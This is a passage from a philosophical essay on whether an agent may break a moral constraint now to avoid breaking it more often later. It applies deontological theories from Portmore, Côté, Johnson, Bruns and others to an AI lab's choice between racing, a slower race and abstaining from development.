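This premise is easy to miss if we describe the choice as one between racing and not racing, because "not racing" covers both running the slower race and abstaining. If a lab that didn't race would run the slower race instead, racing may well be better than not racing, but abstaining is better than running either race.

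Writers on actualism call this the lumping problem. In the Encyclopedia's example, a man could go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and if he didn't gamble he would kill someone. If we compare only gambling with not gambling, he ought to gamble, even though going to work would be better. If the comparison includes all three options, Jackson and Pargetter can say that he ought to go to work. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), another blog post, makes the related point that evaluating options is a separate issue from selecting them. The lab's leaders may have evaluated racing and a slower race correctly but left out the option that matters most.

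Adding an option can change what is permissible. Kamm points out that it may be permissible to kill a murderer if that is the only way to stop him, but not if we could stop him by shooting him in the leg. Similarly, it might be permissible to impose the smaller of two risks when one of them is unavoidable, but we can infer little from that about a lab that can avoid both.

Money, ambition and competition may make it very predictable that the lab will build anyway, but its leaders can't use a prediction about a decision they are making now as a premise in making it. Holly Smith, writing as Holly Goldman in 1978, described a driver called Jones who is stuck behind a slow truck in a tunnel and is about to change lanes illegally. Changing lanes without accelerating would disrupt traffic badly, so it seems that she ought to accelerate. But she will not accelerate, whatever she does about the lanes,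 so it also seems that she ought to stay in her lane. If she follows both conclusions, she accelerates while staying in her lane and hits the truck. Each conclusion relies on a prediction about something she could control at that very moment.

Examples like this led some philosophers to the middle position that a person may take her own failings as given only when she now lacks a certain kind of control over them. They ask which courses of action she can secure. In Cohen and Timmerman's *Probabilism*, a course of action is securable if the agent can form an intention now and, having formed it, would carry out the whole course. Procrastinate can't secure the review, because nothing she intends today will get her to write it.

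A lab that keeps building may well be unable to ensure that it will act carefully for years, but it can be easier to ensure that it stops building. A board that closes the company, returns the investors' money and deletes its models does not have to rely on its own good behaviour next year. Closing the lab would secure nothing if the founders would start another a month later, but that has to be shown. The expense of closing is not much of a defence either. As Kamm reports, Thomson came to think that a trolley driver who could steer so that only he is killed must do so rather than kill the five. Even people who find that too demanding can agree that someone may have to give up a business if they would otherwise put lives at risk.

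The lab's present leaders might instead say that they can't answer for future leaders, because new executives may replace them and investors may insist on speed. If the future leaders are not the same agent as the present ones, the later violations belong to someone else and the case is interpersonal. If the lab counts as one agent throughout, its later decisions are its own free choices even if its chief executive changes, unlike a person's movements during a seizure.

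In an intermediate case, the present leaders may be building an organization they know they will lose control of, which makes them a bit like the epileptic driver or the sleepwalker. They should then start with precautions that endanger nobody, such as keeping voting control, turning down certain investors, or not training a system they wouldn't trust their successors with. Racing may make things worse if it requires more money from the investors whose influence they fear. This defence also undermines the plan it is meant to support, because if the present leaders can't control what their successors do, they can't promise that those successors will use the lead to slow down.

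Perhaps the lab's real fear is that less careful companies would build the same system if it abstained. This is a serious reason, but it makes the case interpersonal, because the lab would then be breaking a constraint to prevent other people's violations. It can't count its rivals' risks to explain why it doesn't abstain, and then count only its own when asked why it may break a constraint for that purpose.

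If the lab is going to build anyway, perhaps it still ought to race now and slow down later rather than run the slower race. This weaker claim has the same form as the possibilist's claim that Procrastinate ought to decline, given that she won't read the paper. It could be useful to a government adviser who has no power to close the lab, but it does not excuse the lab. If a burglar is going to break into a house anyway, he ought to do it while the family is away, but it is still wrong for him to break in.

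### Whether the lab could hold back only with a lead

Suppose the lab is going to build rather than abstain. If it will be able to restrain itself at the late stage, it can slow down then and has no need to race now. If it won't be able to, it will rush through the late stage whether or not it has a lead, and racing now will only add to the early risk.

A defender of the plan can reply that the lab's ability to restrain itself depends on its lead. If a lab slows down for six months, it may lose its place in the market if its nearest rival is two weeks behind, but lose little if the rival is nine months behind. Similarly, MacArthur could resist some bribes but feared that a big enough one would tempt him to give in. A lab that would accept a small loss for safety but not a large one escapes both halves of the dilemma, because it would hold back if it had a lead but not otherwise.

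This is a good reply to the dilemma as stated. How much it helps the intrapersonal argument depends on why the lab could not hold back without a lead.

It may mean that the lab would be unwilling to make the sacrifice needed to avoid the later violation. The violation is then a free choice, and a possibilist will say that the lab should make the sacrifice. An actualist may take the unwillingness as given, but she should then look for harmless ways to make the sacrifice smaller. MacArthur, for example, sent a telegram. A lab could seek an agreement with its rivals, or ask for a law that slows everyone equally. Such efforts may fail, but a lab that hasn't made them can hardly claim that racing is the only way to protect others from its own weakness.

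It may instead mean that slowing down without a lead would be futile, because a rival would overtake the lab and do the dangerous work itself. In that case the lab can restrain itself but can't restrain the rival. Falling behind would not increase the risk the lab imposes, and would probably reduce it. The same goes for a lab that would go bankrupt if it slowed down, since it would then stop training models. On this reading, the plan's second premise, that a lab can slow down only by as much as its lead, is a claim about what other people will do. Someone who cared only about minimizing her own violations would have no reason to mind losing the race.

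Even the lab the reply describes, which will slow down only while it loses little by doing so, will stop being willing at some point. Suppose it needs twelve months of extra safety work at the late stage and has a nine-month lead. After nine months of going slowly, the rival will have caught up, and holding back would again mean letting the rival go first. If the lab really could hold back only because it had a lead, it will return to full speed with three months of the work undone. To avoid that, it must either have gained a longer lead by taking more risk at the early stage or be willing to let someone else go first. If it is willing to do that after nine months, it needs to explain why it could not have done so at the start.

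## Reasons to let an agent minimize its own violations

Suppose that someone will break a constraint several times later unless she breaks it once now, and that no harmless precaution would prevent the later violations. Some philosophers who accept constraints think that she may break it now, and some think that she must. Their reasons differ and do not all cover the same cases.

### If what matters is that I not kill

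What Bruns calls the "agent-centred approach" bases constraints on each person's special concern with her own acts. Simple agent-relativity is the view that this concern covers all her acts equally, whenever she performs them. This view amounts to the lifetime reading of the constraint, so it implies that Ann does better to kill one person today than five tomorrow.

In the interpersonal case, Ann's concern to prevent deaths conflicts with her concern not to become a killer. In the intrapersonal case, both concerns favour killing today, because fewer people die and Ann kills fewer people herself. If she stands by while others kill five, she has killed nobody, but if she refrains today in the intrapersonal case, she will still become a killer tomorrow. So a deontologist who thinks that Ann must refrain has to appeal to something else, such as the time at which she acts or the claims of the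 person she would kill.

But simple agent-relativity would let Ann justify one killing today by preventing just two of her own later ones. She may not even have to be sure about the later ones. Let p be the chance that she will kill five people tomorrow if she kills nobody today. If she ought to minimize the number of people she can expect to kill, she should kill one today whenever 5p > 1, which means whenever p is above 20%.

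The view also gives the most permission to the most dangerous people. Suppose Ann's gentle brother Ben could save the same five people from her by killing the same stranger. On this view, Ben must not kill the stranger, because the five killings would not be his, but Ann must. It is odd that the stranger has less protection against Ann than against Ben because Ann is more murderous.

A philosopher can base constraints on the agent without accepting the simple agent-relativity that Johnson rejects. In *Constraints You and Your Victims*, Steuwer bases them on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims, and argues that this explains why she may not violate a constraint even to minimize her own violations.

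### Weighing one's own violations against other aims

Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, distinguishes two ways in which a moral theory can include constraints. On the side-constraint approach, a person must not perform acts of a certain type for any end, even to perform fewer such acts herself. On the teleological approach, whether she may perform an act depends on how well it serves the ends she ought to have. To get a constraint against breaking promises, a teleologist can give each person the end of minimizing her own promise-breaking and rank it above the end of minimizing everyone's. Abbey then must not break a promise even if doing so would stop Bertha and Carla from each breaking a comparable one. But if Abbey would otherwise break two comparable promises herself, both ends favour breaking one now.

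In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, a later draft of the same paper, Portmore uses a broader definition of "teleologist" that covers anyone who weighs what a person could achieve by breaking a constraint against what she could achieve by keeping it. This includes deontologists who reject consequentialism but think a large enough catastrophe can outweigh a constraint.

In practice, the two approaches can give nearly the same verdicts. A side-constraint theorist can write exceptions into the prohibition, for example by forbidding only those killings of innocents that produce less than 1,000 units of good. A teleologist can give the end of not committing murder absolute priority. But the side-constraint theorist thinks we should aim not to murder because murder is wrong, while Portmore thinks murder is wrong because of the ends we ought to have.

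Portmore prefers the teleological approach partly because he thinks it is simpler. Someone who breaks a trivial promise to save a life does the right thing but should still regret breaking it, which suggests that keeping promises is one of the ends she ought to have. If everyone has to accept such ends anyway, he argues, side constraints add nothing. But the gain in simplicity may be small. A teleologist still has to say how much each end weighs, and weights that fit our judgements about every case could be as complicated as a list of exceptions.

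He also appeals to the principle that if a person ought to have certain ends, and one of two options would achieve them better, she ought to choose that option. If the only end Abbey ought to have is minimizing everyone's promise-breaking, it is then hard to see why she should keep her promise. But Portmore says that either of two further ends would solve this problem: breaking no promises at present, or minimizing her own promise-breaking over time. These correspond to the present and lifetime readings of a constraint, so the principle gives us no reason to choose the lifetime reading over the present one.

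Portmore's own theory, "Kantsequentialism", makes room for both ends. Its main end is not to treat anyone as a mere means, which is roughly to use a person for some purpose without their consent when they could reasonably refuse it. This end has priority over minimizing murders, including one's own, but a large enough number of murders can outweigh it. As a result, a person may treat someone as a mere means to preventing

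- murders by other people, if there are more than m of them;
- murders by herself, if there are more than n of them,

where m is larger than n. Portmore suggests that hundreds of murders by others, or dozens by oneself, might be enough. If n is in the dozens, Ann must not kill one person to avoid killing five.

Portmore is much more permissive about promises. He thinks an agent may break a promise to help a friend move if this will prevent the agent from breaking five comparable promises later. So he lets agents minimize their own violations fairly freely when little is at stake, but seldom when someone would die.

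Portmore's theory also has to deal with violations that are already under way. In Kamm's Guilty Agent Case, a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people. He can save them only by shooting a sixth person and covering the bomb with the body. If his most important duty is to minimize the number of people he kills, it seems he should shoot. Portmore agrees with Kamm that the man must not shoot. Portmore argues that the man has already treated the five as mere means and cannot change that now, but by shooting he would treat a sixth person that way too.

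Portmore also denies that his theory tells people to keep their hands clean. Suppose Ann has given Valentino two doses of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given one dose each to Vladimir and Vasily. Ann now has just enough antidote to save either Valentino or the other two. Portmore thinks she should save the two, even though she could avoid becoming a murderer by saving Valentino.

That leaves cases in which all the violations are still to come. Portmore thinks it is very difficult, if not impossible, to describe one in which treating a person as a mere means now is morally comparable to each of the later acts it would prevent. For example, if Ann kills a stranger today to work off her anger, she uses him, but if she kills five people tomorrow in a rage, she may not be using them for anything.

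A teleologist can choose an end that forbids Ann to minimize her own killings. Portmore mentions that Kieran Setiya and Tom Dougherty have discussed ends such as minimizing the number of killings that people commit in order to prevent other killings. If that end had priority, Ann would have to refrain today, because she would be killing one person to prevent her own killing of five. Portmore finds it deeply implausible that we ought to have such an end. Still, the example shows that the teleological approach does not settle the intrapersonal case until we know which ends the agent ought to have and how much each weighs.

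### From consistent planning to a duty

In *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* (2021), Nicolas Côté defends a stronger claim than Portmore does. He considers someone who must violate some rights now to avoid violating a larger number of at least equally stringent rights later. He says that deontologists disagree about whether she has a duty to do so. He argues that she does, and that this duty follows from widely accepted principles of consistency in choice.

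To see how consistency could lead to such a duty, suppose Ann is driving a train whose brakes have failed. It is Sunday, and she knows that she will face the following choices:

- On Monday, she can turn into a siding, where the train will kill one person and stop, or stay on the main line.
- If she stays on the main line, she will reach a junction on Tuesday, where she must kill either five people on the left or six on the right.

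She has three possible plans. She can turn into the siding, stay on the main line and go left, or stay on the main line and go right. They lead to one, five and six killings. Côté's own premises may differ, but the following four would be enough to show that she has a duty to turn into the siding:

1. On Sunday, Ann may choose only a plan that involves as few killings by her as possible.
2. If she may choose a plan at the outset, she may carry out each step of it when the time comes.
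3. If she may carry out each step of a plan when the time comes, she may choose that plan at the outset.
4. The three plans are the only ones open to her.

The first and fourth premises imply that turning into the siding is the only plan Ann may choose on Sunday. The second premise implies that she may turn on Monday. These premises don't yet show that she must turn, since staying on the main line might also be permissible.

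Suppose it is. Then she may go left on Tuesday, because her only alternative is to kill six. She would be allowed to carry out each step of the plan to stay on the main line and then go left, so by the third premise she could have chosen that plan on Sunday. But the first premise rules that plan out, so she must turn into the siding on Monday.

The conclusion is plausible in this case. Foot's trolley driver may turn towards one person to avoid hitting five, and it would be strange if whether he may turn depended on whether the five were a minute or a day away. The present reading seems to imply that Ann should pass the siding on Monday and then kill five people on Tuesday. Someone who accepts that reading could reply that Ann is already driving the train at the five on Monday, but then the theory depends less on time than it first appeared to.

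Deontologists can still reject the argument in other cases. The fourth premise is false if Ann could refrain on Tuesday, because she would then have a better plan in which she kills nobody.

Deontologists can also reject the first premise when Ann would have to kill the one person in a different way. Suppose there is no siding, and she can stop the train on Monday only by toppling a man onto the track. Kamm thinks a driver must not do this even when he faces the whole choice at a single moment. If Kamm is right, Ann must not plan on Sunday to topple the man either. Deontologists can say this without claiming that constraints are time-relative.

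If constraints are time-relative, the second premise fails. Hammerton's agent follows two rules, one against killing now and a less important one to minimize her killings over her lifetime. On Sunday, none of Ann's plans involves killing anyone that day, so only the lifetime rule affects her choice, and it favours the siding. On Monday, the more important rule forbids her to turn, so she must abandon a plan that was right the day before, although she has learned nothing new. Even if she avoids making a plan that she will have to abandon, on Sunday she still has reason to hope that she will do the wrong thing on Monday.

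Philosophers who study rational choice also argue about the second premise. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of it in his blog post *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, where he considers ideally rational agents whose basic desires stay the same and who learn nothing relevant between their choices. A time-relative constraint gives an agent different aims on different days, so the basic desires of someone who follows one do not stay the same. An argument for the second premise that assumes stable desires would therefore not persuade a deontologist who thinks constraints are time-relative.

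Even for agents who meet his conditions, Schwarz finds exceptions under some forms of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause. In one example, an agent is offered an empty box and a closed one. A predictor has put $100 in the closed box only if she foresaw that he would take just that box. He can also decide by tossing a coin, whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. Afterwards he bets on whether her prediction was right. If he makes the choices one at a time, he should take only the closed box and bet that she was right. If he could choose a whole plan at the start, he should toss the coin and bet that she was wrong. The results differ because an agent who can choose whole plans is likely to find less money in the box. No predictor is adjusting Ann's options, so the example does little to help a deontologist with Ann's case.

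The third premise also has more ordinary exceptions. Maya has an offer to study law with a small bursary, and she thinks neither law nor music is the better choice, with or without the bursary. It seems reasonable for her to give up her law place for a music place, and later to give up the music place for a law place without the bursary. But she could not reasonably have planned both swaps from the start, because they leave her with the same law place and less money. The example does not refute the argument about Ann, because one killing and five killings are not evenly matched in this way. It does, however, show that the third premise is not true in general, so anyone who derives a duty from it has to explain why it holds in Ann's case.

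The argument from consistency is therefore most convincing when the agent cannot avoid the later violations and the early one is permissible on other grounds, as when a driver turns a runaway trolley. If it is doubtful that the early violation is permissible, the same doubt applies to the plan that includes it.

### What people judge about their own promises

Deontologists often appeal to common-sense morality, so ordinary judgements about intrapersonal cases matter to the debate. Portmore discusses a story from *Side Constraints and the Structure of Commonsense Ethics* (Lopez, Zamzow and colleagues, 2009). Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank, who are all moving house within a week. When the time comes, he realizes that he can help either Mark or both Bill and Frank, but not all three.

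In the interpersonal version, Joe has promised to help only Mark, and it is David who has promised to help Bill and Frank. David will be able to help them both only if Joe lets Mark down. Portmore, citing Lopez and colleagues, says we intuitively think that Joe should break his promise to Mark if that lets him keep his own promises to Bill and Frank, but not if it lets David keep his.

In both cases, if Joe breaks his promise, Mark goes without help while Bill and Frank get theirs, so the number of disappointed people cannot explain the difference. Portmore concludes that Joe ought to give more weight to minimizing his own broken promises than to minimizing everyone's, and that the side-constraint approach has trouble explaining our judgement about the first case.

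But a side-constraint theorist has a simple explanation. In the first case Joe has made three promises and cannot keep them all, so it is better to keep two than one. In the second case he has made one promise and can keep it. Someone can accept both judgements and still deny that Joe may break a promise to stop himself from breaking others that he is able to keep.

The story, as Portmore quotes it, also does not say who moves first. If Bill and Frank do, Joe can help them and then be unable to help Mark, in which case he has not broken a promise now to avoid breaking more later. Researchers could test the intrapersonal case more directly by asking about a Joe who can keep all three promises, but who knows that if he helps Mark on Monday he will feel he has done enough and stay at home for the rest of the week. I expect many people would say that this Joe should help Mark and then help Bill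 and Frank too.

Judgements about moving house may also be a poor guide to judgements about killing. Portmore thinks that preventing five broken promises of one's own can justify breaking one, but that justifying one murder may require preventing dozens. And even if nearly everyone agreed about Joe, they could still be wrong. Their agreement would be most damaging to a philosopher who defends constraints mainly because common sense supports them, since she would have to explain why common sense is reliable about David's promises but not about Joe's.

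### What each argument would permit a lab to do

In the invented figures from earlier, a lab that races imposes 2 points of risk at the early stage and 3 at the late stage. In the slower race, it imposes 1 point early and 6 late. Suppose the lab will run one of these races, all the risks it imposes violate the same constraint, and it will use its lead as planned.

On simple agent-relativity, the lab should race, because its total would be 5 points rather than 7. How much of the total comes early makes no difference, so imposing 6 points now and none later would also be better than the slower race. Abstaining would be better than any of these.

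On the teleological approach, the answer depends on how much weight a present violation has compared with a later one. Suppose each point of early risk counts w times as much as a point of late risk. Racing is then better than the slower race if

2w + 3 < w + 6,

which is true when w is below 3. In other words, the lab adds one point of early risk to remove three points of late risk, and that is a good trade only if early points count less than three times as much. If Portmore's suggestion about dozens of murders carried over to risk, the trade would be far from good enough. It may not carry over, because his threshold is for treating people as mere means. A lab that endangers bystanders may be treating them badly without using them for anything.

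A teleologist can also count the risks that rivals impose, but this does little to justify racing over abstaining. On the same figures, the world faces 14 points of risk if the lab races and 15 if it abstains. Racing would lower the world's risk by 1 point but raise the risk the lab itself imposes by 5. If the lab ought to care more about its own violations than about everyone's, it should abstain.

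Côté's conclusion implies that if the lab really had only the two plans, and its early violation were necessary to prevent larger ones later, it would have a duty to race now. Choosing the slower race out of caution would be wrong. But the early violation is not necessary if the lab could close or persuade its rivals to slow down with it.

The appeal to consistency also applies to the second half of the plan. If the lab may race only because racing and then slowing down is its best plan, it has to slow down in the late stage, even if its leaders would by then prefer to keep their lead. If they already know that they won't slow down, that plan is not available to them. They would impose 2 points of risk early and, at full speed, 6 points late, for a total of 8, which is more than the 7 they would have imposed in the slower race.

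## Reasons to forbid an agent to minimize its own violations

Some deontologists think that Ann must not kill one person today even to stop herself from killing five tomorrow. One explanation is based on when she acts. Others are based on the moral status of the person she would kill, or on what she in particular owes him.

### Constraints tied to the present

Johnson rejects simple agent-relativity, which she calls "mere agent-relativity", and holds that constraints are relative to both the agent and the time. Like the present reading, her view forbids Ann to kill on either day. She claims that it answers both the interpersonal and the intrapersonal paradox and fits the motivations behind constraints.

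The claim about motivations matters most, since anyone can get the desired verdict by writing "now" into a rule. It also suggests an argument against simple agent-relativity. Most people who think a surgeon must not cut up a healthy patient for his organs would not change their minds if they learned that she would otherwise do the same to five others next week. They would want someone to stop her from operating on any of them. They objected because she would be using the man's body to solve a problem that had nothing to do with him, and she would still be doing that. Simple agent-relativity also forbids her to operate when other surgeons would do the later killings, but only because operating would add to her own total. So it seems to give the right answer in that case for the wrong reason.

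Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, considers whether a constraint can give way when enough lives are at stake. In her example, Janik can stop a series of nuclear explosions only by killing an innocent bystander, because the detonator is hidden inside him. Johnson thinks that Janik may kill the bystander to save millions, but that the constraint still applies because killing him compromises his dignity. In her view, Janik should feel "tragic-remorse", Stephen de Wijze's term for an emotion that combines guilt and shame with pride and anguish, whereas a rich entrepreneur who saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars can simply be proud.

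Respect for people's dignity is a natural reason to tie constraints to the present. When Ann decides whether to kill the stranger, she is deciding how to treat him. Killing him today would be no more respectful if it kept her from treating five other people even worse tomorrow.

The same rationale helps show when necessity is an excuse. Janik cannot save the millions without killing the bystander, but if Ann is free not to kill the five, she can spare them without killing anyone. If she killed the stranger anyway, she should feel ordinary remorse rather than tragic-remorse, because only her own choices made his death seem necessary.

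A time-relative constraint need not be absolute. Johnson thinks that respect for dignity also requires us to consider the people our inaction affects. It seems to follow that Ann could be justified in killing one person if, because of some condition she cannot control, she would otherwise kill a million. But on this rationale, the number of deaths needed to justify the killing should not depend on who would cause them, since the victims' dignity is the same either way. Portmore, by contrast, thinks that fewer murders are enough to justify it when they would be one's own.

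### Why today should count for more than tomorrow

It is easy to slip a reference to time into a constraint without defending it. In *Illustrating the Paradox of Deontology* (2016), Richard Yetter Chappell, who rejects constraints, considers the reply that we have a special responsibility for our own "(present)" actions. The reply would work just as well without the bracketed word when the killings to be prevented are other people's, but it needs the word when an agent would kill now to avoid killing more later, because the later killings would also be the agent's own actions.

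The fact that something will happen today rather than next month is usually a poor reason to give it more weight. Someone who avoids a filling today and needs the tooth pulled next month has made a mistake, even though all the pain is his. If Ann should care about not being a killer, why should she care more about not being one today than next month?

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests a reply. Parfit criticized the theory that each person should do what is best for himself over his whole life. This theory tells me to give special weight to my own interests but no special weight to my present concerns. Parfit argued that it is unstable, because if it can matter that a life is mine, it can also matter that a concern is mine now. A defender of time-relative constraints could make the same argument against someone who thinks it matters whether a killing is Ann's but not whether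 she would commit it now. This challenges simple agent-relativity, but it doesn't show that the present matters, because someone could respond by giving up both kinds of relativity and becoming a consequentialist.

Another reply is Thomson's point that an agent who asks what she may do is asking about her present options. This is true, and it explains why a rule has to apply to her when she chooses, but not why the rule should require her to ignore or discount what her choice will lead her to do later. The man with the bad tooth can also choose only among his present options, and he should still consider how his choice will affect him next month.

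A more promising reply appeals to control. If Ann is free not to kill the five, "otherwise I will kill five people" is a poor justification for killing the stranger, because whether she kills them is up to her. A kidnapper who says he had to take one child because he would otherwise have taken five is wrong, since he could have taken none. But this reply works only if the later killings would be freely chosen. If Ann will kill the five in her sleep, the reply gives no reason to treat her present act as especially important.

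It is also unclear how long the present lasts. Suppose Ann poisons someone with small doses over two weeks. On the second day, are the remaining doses part of what she is doing now, or are they future acts? The answer cannot depend on when the victim dies, because pressing a button today that kills him next year would be a present violation. It seems to depend on what she is choosing. This matters for an AI lab because its early stage may last for years and involve hundreds of decisions. If only the current decision is present, most of the early stage is in the future too. A time-relative constraint would then forbid the lab to impose risk this month, even to avoid imposing more next month, well before the late stage begins.

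The date therefore does little to explain why Ann must refrain, and what she would do to the stranger explains more. A time-relative constraint is most plausible as a way of saying that the stranger has a claim on her that her later conduct cannot cancel.

### Clean hands

Critics of constraints often say that a person who obeys them cares too much about her own moral record. If Ann lets other people murder five victims because she does not want to become a murderer, she seems to care more about that record than about the victims' lives. This is one form of Bruns's value paradox. He doubts that a special concern with one's own acts can answer it, since we expect moral values to matter from more than one person's point of view.

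Johnson deals with the clean hands objection in the same paper. If Ann cared above all about her record, she would kill the stranger today, because one killing is a better record than five. By refraining, she accepts the worse record. The objection works better against simple agent-relativity, which tells her to kill him to keep her total down, than against Johnson's view.

A critic could answer that Ann now has an even pettier concern, which is to keep her hands clean today. That criticism is fair if she refrains because she thinks "let me not be a killer yet", but not if she thinks "I can't do this to him", since her concern is then for him. The rule that she must not kill today is compatible with either thought, so citing the rule is not enough to answer the objection.

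*Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* (2020) agrees that deontologists should not base constraints on the value that an agent's own purity has for her. It proposes limits on what people are accountable for, and argues that these limits can be interpreted without giving priority to clean hands. The limits may help explain why Ann should not kill to prevent killings by other people, since she is arguably not accountable for what murderers do when she refuses. They help much less to explain why she should not kill now to prevent her own later killings, because however narrowly we draw the limits, she will be accountable for the five people she freely kills tomorrow.

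### The status of the person who would be killed

Bruns tries to explain constraints without giving anyone a special concern with her own acts. He develops Kamm's idea that people are inviolable, which means, roughly, that others may not harm them in certain ways even to bring about something better. Inviolability depends on what others may do to a person, not on what they actually do, so a murder victim is as inviolable as anyone else, and murdering him is wrong because he is inviolable.

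Killing one person to save five from murder does not protect anyone's inviolability. If the killing were permissible, it would be permissible to kill anyone, including the five, when that would prevent enough murders. If it is impermissible, everyone keeps the higher status of a person who may not be killed for this purpose, even the five who are about to be murdered. Bruns says his own version of this argument, the "hyperinviolability account", gives priority to our moral standing over the significance of what might happen to us.

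One of his examples shows how this differs from a special concern with one's own acts. You must not murder your rich uncle to give your inheritance to charity, even if James will otherwise murder two uncles, each half as rich, for the same purpose. On the agent-centred approach, your first concern should be to avoid doing wrong yourself. But if you, rather than James, will otherwise murder the two uncles next month, that concern seems to require murdering the rich uncle today. The rich uncle's status is the same in both cases, so if it protects him in the first, it should protect him in the second.

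The same reasoning applies to Ann, although the argument below is an inference from the idea of inviolability and not one that Bruns gives:

1. The stranger's status makes it wrong to kill him merely because his death would prevent more killings.
2. His status does not depend on who would commit those killings.
3. If Ann kills him today, she kills him merely because his death would prevent more killings.
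4. So it is wrong for Ann to kill him today.

The second premise is the questionable one. Someone could suggest a slightly weaker status that protects people from being killed to prevent killings by others, but not from being killed to prevent more killings by the same killer. This would make everyone only a little less inviolable. But it would bring back the odd result that the stranger has less protection against Ann than against her gentle brother Ben. It is hard to see why a status meant to reflect the victim's worth would depend on who the killer is.

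Kamm's Guilty Agent Case, in which a bomber must not shoot a sixth person to save the five his bomb threatens, also supports the second premise. The bomber has already started the threat, so the case does not settle what Ann may do about killings she has not yet begun. It does suggest that a victim remains protected even when an agent is trying to reduce the number of killings she herself commits.

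#### Agent-neutral constraints

Bruns thinks constraints are agent-neutral, meaning that they don't rest on a concern that differs from person to person. The usual view is that constraints are agent-relative, which Tom Dougherty calls the "Textbook View".

Dougherty also offered an agent-neutral formula, which Chappell quotes in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021): "Each agent should ensure that no one kills to prevent more killings by others." This rule gives everyone the same aim, yet it still forbids Ann to kill one person to stop other people from killing five.

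The last two words leave out the intrapersonal case, since the killings Ann would prevent are her own. We can fix this by deleting them, so that the rule forbids anyone to kill in order to prevent more killings by anyone. Ann must then refrain today, and also tomorrow if she would be killing for that reason. The ordinary prohibition on murder covers killings done for other reasons. The rule isn't time-relative, because it doesn't mention the present, but it still bars Ann from minimizing her own killings.

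But the puzzle returns if we treat the rule as a goal of minimizing violations. Suppose Ann will kill two people next week, each to prevent more killings, unless she kills one person today to stop herself. If the goal is to minimize preventive killings, she should commit one today. We could add a rule against killing to prevent preventive killings, but then we could construct the same kind of case for that rule. Inviolability avoids the problem only if it limits what Ann may do to a person without also requiring her to minimize violations.

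#### Doubts about inviolability

Some philosophers who accept constraints do not think that the value of being inviolable can explain them. This value-based defence is one of the main targets of McNaughton and Rawling's *On Defending Deontology*, which attributes it to Warren Quinn, Kamm and Thomas Nagel. McNaughton and Rawling's own defence follows W. D. Ross in holding that what is right does not depend on what is good. One reason to doubt the value-based defence is that the value of a status seems to be poor evidence that we have it, just as the fact that immortality might be wonderful is no reason to think people are immortal.

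A second doubt concerns the choice of status. If people are more important because others may not kill them to save five, perhaps they would also be more important if others had to save them at almost any cost. Bruns discusses such a rival status, which he calls "saveability". Someone who puts saveability first could argue that the five matter more if Ann must do whatever it takes to keep them alive, even kill the stranger.

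Bruns also accepts that the inviolability account faces its own version of the value paradox. The five could reasonably ask what use their high moral status is if it leaves them dead. When the killings are Ann's own and she is free to refrain, she can answer much better than in the interpersonal case, because she can respect their status tomorrow by not killing them. If she will be unable to refrain, their complaint is as strong as in the interpersonal case.

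### What Ann owes the stranger

In a paper that appeared online in October 2022, Steuwer defends a relational justification that starts with the agent but is not based on her alone. He says that it bars an agent from minimizing her own violations without making her excessively concerned with herself.

One possible relational explanation, which may differ from Steuwer's, is that Ann owes it to the stranger not to kill him, and owes the same to each of the five. These are six separate duties, not a single duty to wrong as few people as possible. If she kills the stranger, she has to justify this to him. Saying that she would otherwise have wronged other people even more does not release her from what she owed him, because he can reply that she should not wrong them either.

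Suppose a man owes money to six people and could repay them all. He knows that if he pays the first, he will feel generous and gamble away what he owes the other five. It would be absurd for him to tell the first creditor that he is withholding the money out of respect for his debts. He owes each creditor, and he could pay the first today and still be able to pay the others.

This also suggests how a relational view can answer the charge of self-concern. When someone keeps a promise to a friend, her reason is that she owes it to the friend, and she need not think about whether she is reliable. Similarly, Ann's reason for not killing the stranger is what she owes him. That reason is about the stranger, even though it applies to Ann in particular because she is the one who would kill him.

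The view is harder to defend when Ann cannot meet all her duties. Suppose she is driving a runaway trolley and must hit either the stranger or the five. She stands in the same relation to all six, and each can say that she owes it to him not to run him over. Nothing in the relation explains why the stranger's claim should win. A relational view could let her choose by how many people she would hit. It could still forbid her to topple the stranger onto the track, because she would then be using him to stop the trolley, whereas she would not be using any of the five by running them over. On this version, Ann may sometimes minimize her violations when she is bound to wrong someone, but she may not create a new victim to reduce her violations when she could avoid them all.

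*Civic Trust* (Preston-Roedder 2017) gives another relational rationale for constraints, based on what makes a person worthy of trust. Someone who has civic trust in people is, roughly, unafraid to deal with them and relies on their goodwill instead of on secrecy, force or constant vigilance. A woman who rides a city bus without watching everyone's hands trusts the other passengers in this way. Preston-Roedder argues that a person can be worthy of such trust only if she observes certain constraints on how she treats people, and that being worthy of it is part of living in harmony with others.

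The intrapersonal case is awkward for this rationale because Ann, who is going to kill five people tomorrow, is already untrustworthy and so seems to lose nothing by killing the stranger today. But the rationale is meant to identify the principles people should observe, not to reward those who are already trustworthy. A trustworthy person would kill nobody on either day. Killing the stranger brings Ann no closer to being trustworthy, and the stranger would have good reason to fear her if he knew her plan.

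Preston-Roedder is more permissive about risk. On this view, police officers can be willing to risk injuring a bystander in a car chase after a violent criminal and be no less worthy of trust, as long as the chase is necessary and the risk is proportionate to the good they expect to do. So even if Ann must not kill one person to stop herself from killing five, it does not follow that a lab must never impose a small risk to avoid imposing a larger one.

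### What everyone else should hope for

Chappell raises a different challenge for deontologists by asking whether we should want other people to obey constraints. He made the core argument in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) and developed it in *Preference and Prevention* (*Free & Equal*, 2025). In his main example, five agents are each about to murder a different victim, and a sixth, Protagonist, can prevent the murders only by killing another innocent person.

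Chappell distinguishes two views a deontologist could take of what an onlooker should hope. On the "robust" view, the onlooker should generally hope that Protagonist does the right thing and refrains from killing the one. On the "quiet" view, constraints matter only to the person they apply to, so the onlooker can hope that Protagonist kills the one.

Chappell imagines a deontologist called Ard to show what is odd about the quiet view. Ard sees someone hesitating to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, and shouts at the person to push. When told to do it himself, Ard refuses because it would be wrong. He admits it would be wrong for the other person too, but says that is no concern of his. Chappell thinks Ard makes a fetish of his own moral purity, and compares him with Anders, who shouts "no" and may even tackle the person to prevent the killing. Chappell thinks both are mistaken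 but considers Anders more principled.

#### The argument against the robust view

Chappell then argues that the robust view is untenable. The argument compares four outcomes:

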